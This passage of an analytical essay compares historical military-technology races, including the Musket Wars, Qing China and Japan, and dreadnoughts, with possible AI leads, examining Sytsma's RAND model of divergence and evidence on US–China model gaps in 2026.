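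Historians also disagree about why the wars ended. According to Belich, they began because some Māori had muskets and potatoes and stopped because everyone had them. By the 1830s most tribes were heavily armed, and NZHistory's *End of the wars* notes that quick, decisive battles no longer seemed possible. It adds that people were tired of war, tribal economies could no longer support it, and missionaries had gained influence. The historian Matthew Wright considers exhaustion the most important cause, according to *Guns and Utu*, a review in New Zealand Books of his book of the same name.

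The spread of muskets widened the wars before it helped to end them. Ngāpuhi had lost their dominance by 1828 at the latest, but serious fighting continued well into the 1830s as newly armed tribes attacked neighbours who had fewer guns or none. Once almost everyone had guns and better forts, campaigns were as draining as before but much less likely to succeed, which probably made exhausted tribes more willing to settle.

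### Adoption capacity

According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, whether a rival copies a new weapon or looks for a way around it depends on how much money and reorganisation adoption requires. The reorganisation can include changes to recruitment, training and who gets promoted. Horowitz treats a military innovation as a whole system for using force, including the device. By that standard, Ngāpuhi had muskets at Moremonui but had not yet adopted musket warfare.

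A state that can afford the weapon and reorganise its forces to use it will probably adopt it. One that can't do both is more likely to counter it, find an ally or drop out of the competition. Expensive weapons favour rich states, but weapons that require a lot of reorganisation can favour smaller or younger rivals, because successful organisations have more habits and careers to disrupt.

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Result |
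|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states adopted, and many that could have done so relied on an ally |
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few adopted, and most countered, allied or dropped out |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Some newer groups adopted, and several older ones did not |

After the Second World War, several countries bought or built aircraft carriers, but far fewer mastered carrier warfare. A carrier is of little use without aircraft, escorts, supply ships and thousands of trained people, and a navy needs more than one because each spends long periods under repair.

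Money was the main obstacle to matching a rival's battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete. Britain had more of those older ships than anyone, so Germany had fewer to replace. Horowitz concluded, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, that this helped Germany gain on Britain. Britain still had more of the new ships when war broke out in 1914 because it had continued to outspend Germany on them. A new generation of technology can erase part of a country's lead, but a richer country may be able to rebuild it by spending more.

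Suicide terrorism needs very little money, so in Horowitz's theory its adoption depends mostly on how hard it is for a group to change its organization. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz argues that established groups had more layers of command at which someone could block a change. They had also built up skills that a suicide attack would waste, since it kills the attacker.

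The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca instead emphasise the attitudes of a group's supporters. The IRA and ETA depended on communities that might have turned against them if they had used suicide bombers. Horowitz accepts that popular support can matter but thinks his theory explains the choices of more groups. Comparing these three groups can't show which explanation is better, because they differed in both respects.

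The theory would also be untestable if anyone could explain a failure by saying afterwards that the organisation must have been too rigid. Horowitz tries to avoid this by using signs that an observer could check in advance, such as an organisation's age, how much it spends on experiments and how narrowly it defines its main task. These measures are rough, because an old organisation can still be flexible, as the American navy was in the 1920s and 1930s.

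### Japan and Qing China

Nineteenth-century Japan and China faced Western steamships and modern guns at around the same time. Britain defeated the Qing, China's ruling dynasty, in the First Opium War of 1839–42. An American squadron arrived off Japan in 1853 and demanded that the country open its ports. Both governments soon began to buy Western weapons.

From the 1860s, Qing officials followed a policy called self-strengthening. They built a large arsenal in Shanghai and a shipyard in Fuzhou, hired foreign instructors and ordered warships from Europe. By the late 1880s, China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships that were bigger and better protected than anything in the Japanese navy. But the dynasty left much of its older system in place. Provincial leaders raised and paid for their own forces, and China had four regional fleets without an effective common command. The northern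 fleet gave the Fuzhou squadron almost no help when France destroyed it in 1884.

Japan changed its government before it built a navy comparable to Western ones. Two of its domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and lost. They then bought Western arms, and in 1868 they helped overthrow the shogun, Japan's military ruler. The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special place as the country's warriors. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, starting a civil war that the conscript army won.

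China and Japan fought over Korea in 1894–95. At the Battle of the Yalu River in September 1894, China lost five ships and Japan lost none. The two Chinese battleships stayed afloat despite taking many hits, so the armour China had bought worked. But the Chinese fleet was short of good shells, and the Japanese ships had newer guns that fired much faster. China's southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war. According to an often repeated story, after the northern fleet surrendered, a Chinese officer asked Japan to return one ship because it belonged to the Guangdong fleet, which had not been involved. China had to give up Taiwan and pay a huge indemnity.

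This fits adoption-capacity theory well, because China spent the money but did not reorganise enough, while Japan did both. But other differences between the two countries weaken the comparison. The Qing had to recover from the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, and had much more territory to defend. In the years before the war with Japan, the court diverted naval funds to rebuild a palace, and the fleet bought no major ships after 1888. A better-funded fleet with the same organisation might have done much better.

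The historian Benjamin Elman argues that China's self-strengthening movement came to be seen as a failure largely because China lost its 1894–95 war with Japan. Before the war, many foreign observers rated China's navy above Japan's. If well-informed people could not tell which country had adopted foreign military technology successfully until the two fought, a government today might also misjudge how well it or its rival can adopt a new technology.

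### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

Muskets were easy to buy and fairly easy to repair. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that advanced weapons have since become so complex that a follower can no longer catch up quickly by imitating the leader. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the early twentieth century and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A small fault in one part can affect many others, so designers have to solve a growing number of problems they couldn't have predicted.

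Much of the knowledge needed to copy a weapon is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. A spy can steal the drawings of a jet engine without learning how to cast turbine blades that survive its heat. The knowledge is also spread across many engineers and suppliers, so a rival can't acquire it by hiring a few of them. Modern weapons have less in common with civilian products than earlier weapons did, so a country with excellent factories may still lack the skills to make them.

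Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships that could match Britain's, and its first dreadnought entered service about three years after the British original. China seemed to have better conditions for imitating the American F-22 stealth fighter than Germany had for imitating the dreadnought, including a large industrial base, foreign technology and extensive cyber-espionage. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and at first relied on Russian engines or less capable Chinese ones. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22.

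Two comparisons can't establish a trend for all weapons, and outsiders have limited information about how well a secret aircraft performs. Since 2019, China has also begun fitting the J-20 with improved engines of its own, and in late 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. This progress is compatible with the argument, which is about the time and cost of catching up, but it suggests that complexity delays a determined follower and may not stop one.

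The argument also applies only to copying, and a follower may be able to counter a weapon it can't reproduce. Some complex products are easy to duplicate once they exist. For example, anyone who steals an AI model's trained parameters can run the model on suitable hardware, although they may not be able to build its successor.

### From selected cases to a general pattern

Historians and political scientists write about cases like these partly because their outcomes were dramatic, so the cases are a biased sample. Few books describe new weapons that made little difference. Even in the Musket Wars, guns did not at first decide the hard-fought battles in Taranaki, according to newzealandwars.co.nz, though the first muskets startled people there.

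The Musket Wars show that a lead lasting only a few years can destroy communities that would have been able to arm themselves later. But a single case, however well documented, isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require a list of military innovations drawn up without regard to their results, including those that spread before anyone could exploit them.

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, came closer to an unbiased sample, although they were instead studying what had driven the development and spread of military technology over almost 10,000 years before industrialisation. They chose 35 areas across the world, each about 100 kilometres square, and identified the 373 societies that had occupied them at the start of each century. For each society they recorded which of 46 military technologies it had, such as types of armour, projectile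 and fortification, and combined these into a score.

One theory that they tested holds that technology grows according to

dT/dt = kNT

where T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world and k is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to build on. The results supported both parts of this. An area's score depended most on its score a century earlier, and it rose faster when the world's population was larger. Scores also rose faster in areas close to the Silk Routes, the trade network across Eurasia, and in areas that had iron and cavalry. Without the terms for an area's own past and its cultural relatives, the remaining factors still explained about 72 percent of the variation.

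Nomads on the Eurasian steppe combined horse-riding with powerful bows. Over several centuries, the farming societies to the south responded by taking up riding themselves. They also developed better armour, crossbows and fortifications to protect themselves against cavalry.

A society's connections to other societies mattered more to its later military technology than its population, its territory or the sophistication of its government, none of which had a detectable effect. Arabia's societies were small in the early centuries CE, but they acquired many of the weapons common in Eurasia around 300 CE, as they were drawn into trade with the Roman and Persian empires.

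This seems to contradict Horowitz, who treats the adopter's characteristics as central. But an old and sophisticated bureaucracy may be rigid, so the study did not measure the flexibility Horowitz has in mind. The timescales also differ. Wealth and organisation could decide who adopts a weapon within ten years even if nearly every connected society has it after two hundred.

The study also cannot show whether early leads were decisive, because it samples each area only once a century, and a conflict as short as the Musket Wars could begin and end between two samples. Turchin and colleagues also say that their data do not distinguish societies that adopted a technology from societies that were conquered by people who had it. A similar study of the Chatham Islands in 1800 and 1900 would show that muskets had spread there, but not that the people who brought them had killed or enslaved the people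 already living there.

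## When does a lead grow, and when does it close?

Ngāpuhi's muskets helped the tribe buy more muskets, but it still lost its lead because its rivals could buy guns too. A lead in AI also depends on whether the leader can use its advantage to get further ahead faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma's study for RAND, an American policy research organisation, mathematically models this contest between two blocs in a world where AGI can do any work that a human can.

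### Three connected gaps

The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, is how much more of its work the leader's economy gives to AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more computing capacity the leader has for running AI. These three gaps together determine the income gap, y.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Parity is therefore 0, a twofold lead is about 0.7 and a hundredfold lead is about 4.6. The gaps change over time according to three equations:

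dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The technology gap grows as the leader learns from using AI and usually shrinks as the follower copies the leader. The leader learns only from AI that is running, so the first equation uses the deployment gap or the hardware gap, whichever is smaller. The deployment gap grows when better technology makes AI worth using more widely. It shrinks as the follower catches up, or when the leader runs short of hardware. The hardware gap grows when the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres.

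| Symbol | What it does | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Closes the technology gap through copying if negative, or makes the gap feed its own growth if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Closes the deployment gap as the follower takes up AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Closes the hardware gap as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
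| β | Turns the leader's extra use of AI into better technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Holds back deployment when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns extra income into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Sets how much work a unit of AI does compared with a human | 1 to 16 |
| α | Sets capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Sets how fast ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, wears out | 0.07 to 0.12 |

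A λ of −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The measure of deployment already includes the multiplier η, so η does not appear in the equations. Its upper limit of 16 represents an AI that works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and is about four times as efficient as a person.

The income gap is y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z), where k is the gap in ordinary capital. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, this simplifies to y = x + z. If investment responds slowly, the leader takes years to build the factories and offices that its technology justifies, and the pace depends on δ. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z, because AI that a country cannot run adds nothing to its income.

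Some of the ranges are based on past experience. Sytsma based λz on smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and λh on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a percent of world output, roughly today's spending on cloud computing, to 10 percent, a wartime effort. β and ρ had no precedent, so their ranges run from no effect to a very strong one.

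### The two conditions for divergence

If better AI speeds up AI research enough to make λx positive, the technology gap widens by itself. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. But a lead can also widen when λx is negative, even though the follower steadily copies the leader's technology.

Suppose the head start is over, so φ, ξ and ψ are all zero, and hardware is plentiful. The technology gap grows only if what the leader learns from use, βz, exceeds what the follower copies, |λx|x. (The vertical bars mean the size of a number without its minus sign.) That requires z/x to be more than |λx|/β. The deployment gap grows only if ρx exceeds |λz|z, which requires z/x to be less than ρ/|λz|. Both gaps can grow at once only if the lower limit is below the upper one. Rearranging gives the condition

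βρ > λxλz

When this holds, the gaps settle into a fixed proportion and widen together. Otherwise they both eventually close.

Now suppose the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. The hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation, and with fast investment the income gap becomes x + h. The hardware equation is then

dh/dt = μx + (λh + μ)h

The same reasoning applies, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The technology and hardware gaps grow together if

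βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Neither λz nor τ appears in this condition. If the contest is decided by who can build data centres, the follower gains nothing by catching up in its plans for using AI.

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several scenarios. In the "scaling wall", followers catch up quickly and AI improves little with use. In the "stable gap", followers catch up more slowly and AI improves moderately with use. In the "development flywheel", followers catch up fairly quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from using AI.

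| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, grows | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, grows | 0.09 > 0.02, grows |

In the scaling wall case, one of the two gaps would grow only if the deployment gap were more than five times the technology gap, and the other only if the deployment gap were less than two-fifths of the technology gap. The lead closes because both conditions can't hold at once.

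In the stable gap, a shortage of hardware stops the leader from pulling away. Its planned deployment soon exceeds the capacity of its data centres, and it reinvests too little to keep up. The gap then closes, but a fourfold lead would take about 32 years to shrink to twofold, so the gap still looks stable after 20 years. With slightly more reinvestment (μ = 0.065 instead of 0.05), the lead would grow.

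In the development flywheel, the gap between the leader and its rival doubles about once a year when hardware is plentiful and every four and a half years when it is scarce. The gap is the logarithm of the leader's advantage, so each doubling squares that advantage. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold.

Whether a lead grows depends only on the strength of the feedback, because neither condition includes the size of the head start. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the income gap but doesn't change either condition.

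### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values of these parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from the ranges and simulating 20 years of each contest. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow.

Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within the 20 years. To reach that gap from parity, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A leader with a hundred times the follower's income that spent a tenth of it on hardware would spend as much each year as the follower earned in ten years.

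A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not make convergence rarer. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one, while the share that converged stayed between 20 and 22 percent.

Another 16 to 38 percent of runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs, the leader's income after 20 years averaged 1.3 times the follower's, a smaller gap than the current one in income per head between the United States and Britain. So although about four-fifths of all runs diverged, fewer than that ended in domination.

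Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 runs without it, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the development flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel seldom works alone because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware, and the leader then has to buy more. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's essay on the study. The fastest runs took about three years.

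The 96 percent figure partly reflects the range for λx. About 62 percent of the values between −0.30 and 0.50 are positive, and every run with a positive λx diverges. So roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing progress, and nearly four-fifths of those reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining runs, only about one in 18 reached that gap, and more than half converged. The simulations support Sytsma's claim that a decisive economic advantage doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but they suggest that an extreme advantage is unlikely without one.

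### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once it was clearly behind. For each run that ended in a hundredfold gap, he went back to the moment the income gap first reached fivefold, changed the parameters to represent a policy, and reran the rest of the contest.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's research and its supply of hardware. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02, and makes hardware shortages hold back deployment more. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The strong version of each policy makes these changes one and a half times as large, and the weak version half as large.

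| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if progress was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

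Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because of the size of the policy Sytsma tested. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50, so the policy can turn λx negative only in runs where self-reinforcement was already weak. A policy that halved the leader's rate of self-improvement might do much better, if any follower could carry it out. The high success rate in the other runs is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

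Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, in which strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if the follower started early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well in them over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

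A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may also be unable to deny the leader anything. To do so, it would need to control something the leader could not easily replace, as China does with refined rare earths. Most of the familiar ways to deny a rival something, such as export controls on advanced chips, are available mainly to the leader.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The percentages from the simulations are not probabilities. Uniform draws make every value in a range equally likely, but nobody has evidence that a λx of 0.45 is as likely as one of −0.10. If the range for λx had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had self-reinforcing progress, and far fewer would have ended in a hundredfold gap. The simulations also draw each value independently, although companies learning a lot from using AI may go together with better AI spreading quickly through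 the economy.

The upper limit for λx comes from an estimate of how fast automated research could improve AI software. Software progress currently has about the same effect as doubling compute every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. The extra speed is three times the current rate, so the leader gains 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53 a year.

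Using this number for λx is a problem because it measures how quickly the leader pulls away, whereas the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, x, to get that speed. The two agree only when x equals 1, a lead of about 2.7 times. The model makes smaller leads grow more slowly than the estimate implies, and larger leads grow faster. The estimate gives no reason to make the speed proportional to the gap, and many of the hundredfold gaps may be partly due to this step.

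The model's treatment of catching up has the opposite limitation. It assumes that the follower closes the same share of the gap each year, however far behind it is. In practice, a follower that is further behind may find more that is easy to copy, and may try harder. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers closed a larger share of wider gaps, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large gap.

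In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the race ends when a country reaches a set level of capability, so a lead only has to last until then. If AGI brings an early and irreversible prize, it matters little whether the gap would have closed after 20 years.

In the RAND model, the follower can also never do better than draw level, because the leader starts level or ahead in all three gaps and a lead in one can only help it in the others. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and reaches a different result. The United States keeps a steady lead in output while AI is a tool that assists workers. Once AI systems produce things independently, growth depends more on how many of them a country runs and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap and, under certain conditions, move ahead.

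A real contest could easily begin with each side ahead in something. Sytsma points out that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. The equations allow for this if one of the starting gaps is negative. In the development flywheel with plentiful hardware, technology and deployment have equal weight, so a country 20 percent ahead in technology and 30 percent behind in deployment would end up as the follower, and the feedback would work against it.

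The assumption that AI can replace humans in all work removes another limit on a lead's growth. If some tasks still need people, each additional AI system adds less to output, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deploying AI. Sytsma finds that a rival can still gain a decisive advantage, because this limit weakens as AI takes over more of the economy.

The model leaves out several of the follower's options from the first section. The follower cannot form an alliance, because there are only two blocs, and it cannot go to war. The model also assumes that AGI always does what its operators want, so its equations don't cover a leader that loses control of its AI or slows down to avoid losing control.

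### How technology has spread between countries

The history of ordinary technologies offers a partial check on the model. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, finds that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when each country adopted a technology from the curve of its use over time. Use tends to rise steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flatten out, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted late. In the 2008 version of their study, this method dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The study left out nearly a third of the estimates as implausible because they dated adoption to more than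 ten years before the technology was invented.

Newer technologies have spread much faster. The delay between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, but personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. This acceleration began long before digital technology.

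Some followers closed the gap completely. In 1870 Japan's income per head was 42 percent of the average for the countries now in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 1980 it was 26 percent above that average, and Japan was adopting new technologies about as fast as the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did.

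This is weaker evidence that leads in AI will fade than it seems, because a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both the arrival and the use of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries' adoption delays shrank towards those of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The patterns of adoption and use account for about three-quarters of that increase.

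These results support the model's separation of technology from deployment, since copying an invention did not give most countries the income that came with it. But the simulated gaps widen much faster than the historical one. The historical gap took 180 years to widen from 1.9 to 7.2, which required Western incomes to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than incomes in the rest of the world. A hundredfold gap in 20 years requires a difference of 26 points. The historical record is therefore good evidence that an income gap can widen while technology spreads, but it contains no example of a gap widening this fast.

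The model may be generous to followers in one respect. Countries' use of a typical technology has converged by about 4 percent a year, as Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, report. At that rate a gap takes about 17 years to halve, whereas the range for λz implies between two and eight years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, so AI might still fall within the range. (Each technology can converge in this way while the overall gap in use widens, because new technologies keep arriving and poor countries have started further behind in them.)

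More recent evidence is harder to interpret. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this research to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that developing countries used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced countries did, but that the gap was closing for technologies invented after 1990. The figure was 98 percent for third-generation mobile networks and 135 percent for fourth-generation ones.

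But the study's only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the data for them count people who live within reach of a signal, many of whom may not own a phone that can use it. For personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, which are slightly older, developing countries were still at 50 percent or less. The apparent convergence may therefore come from measuring access instead of use.

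None of these studies tests the feedback loops directly. To estimate adoption dates, Comin and Hobijn had to assume that a country's income affects its adoption of each technology, but that adoption doesn't affect income. The RAND model needs both effects, because the leader's technology has to raise its income enough to pay for more hardware. Averages over more than a hundred countries are also a weak guide to a determined rival with its own chip industry and research laboratories. Japan after 1870 is probably a better guide, though it was catching up with technologies that could not improve themselves.

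Access to AI has spread quickly. The United States accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's traffic to generative AI services when they launched, but only about 25 percent a month later, according to Fink and colleagues. By the middle of 2023, ChatGPT had around 500 million users a month. But the deployment gap depends on how much of a country's work AI does, and website traffic doesn't measure that, since a visit counts the same whether it comes from a student asking for help with an essay or a company that has handed its accounts to AI.

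## How large are the leads in AI, and why might months matter more?

Website traffic can't show how much work a country has handed to AI. The gap between AI models is easier to measure because anyone can give two models the same test. In late 2026 the leading American companies seem to be within a few months of each other, and China's best models are probably about half a year behind them. These leads are short by historical standards. Germany, for example, needed about three years to answer Britain's first dreadnought. But a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI improves fast enough during that time.

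### The gaps in late 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) writes that the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observes that the three American companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years.

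Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In data that run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. According to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months in September 2026. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the gap is only two or three months, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

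China Daily also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and about 3 percent in the autumn. A 3 percent gap is consistent with a six-month gap, because two models that both get most of the questions right will have close scores even if one is much better at the hardest tasks.

Cyberattacks are one such task. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that measured whether each model could develop a complete working attack from a software flaw it was given. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study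 shows*, 2026). So a country can be almost level on average but far behind in a skill that would matter in a conflict.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes a different problem with measuring gaps in months. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as one of the leader's. Suppose the leader releases models scoring 100 in January and 110 in July, and the follower releases one scoring 105 in September. The follower is eight months behind if you compare its model with the January one and two months behind if you compare it with the July one. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap five months.

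Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. It also puts the gap at eight points on Epoch AI's index. But in Epoch's record of the frontier, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 in March 2026, so the leaders took seven months to gain that much. Progress may have been faster later in 2026, or the difference may come from how Epoch averages the lags, so a single figure in months is only a rough guide.

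All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than anything it has released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared two unreleased Anthropic models with public ones of the same date and found differences worth about three weeks of progress. That probably understates the gap, because dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap between the countries is larger than the public one.

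Better tests may not settle the matter soon. In a METR report from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the skills models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to test.

### How followers catch up

Once a laboratory publishes an idea and shows that it works, rivals don't have to come up with it themselves and can skip most of the failed attempts that preceded it. Even a chart of results can help them. When OpenAI published its record of progress in training, its chief scientist acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

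Researchers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains almost half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. The American lead therefore depends partly on people who could take their skills elsewhere.

Theft could close a gap faster than hiring, because a thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished model at once. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, US Vice President J.D. Vance said in 2025 that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. Outsiders can't tell how often such theft happens, since both the thief and the victim may prefer to keep quiet.

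A follower can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This copies some of the rival's abilities without repeating the research that produced them. The follower can't use distillation on a model that the leader keeps to itself.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the extraction of capabilities from American models. The chairmen want to penalise this practice, so they have a reason to emphasise it. If they are right, American companies could widen their lead by detecting and blocking distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown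 on it among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

Most of the report is about technology moving the other way. It finds that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The chairmen found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. They compare this to the use of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars.

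This adoption could weaken the American lead even if no Chinese model improves. American firms that run Chinese models still become more productive, which helps the American economy. But American developers don't receive the money these firms save and can't spend it on chips, which weakens the link between income and hardware in the RAND model. The report describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that Chinese developers have begun trying to earn money from it.

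Nobody knows how large this effect is, partly because a company can run a downloaded model without telling anyone. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many models. According to China Daily, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model there in the month to early October. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

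### What keeps followers behind

By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Developers need compute to train a model, to test ideas for the next one and to run the finished product for customers. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has to do less of at least one of these.

American-led export controls are meant to preserve that advantage by denying China the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Chinese experts agree that chips are a weakness. Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

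Yet *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reports that China has been catching up rapidly despite the controls. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul reports that the model reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. This shows that a Chinese company can build a popular model without American hardware, though it doesn't prove that the model is at the frontier.

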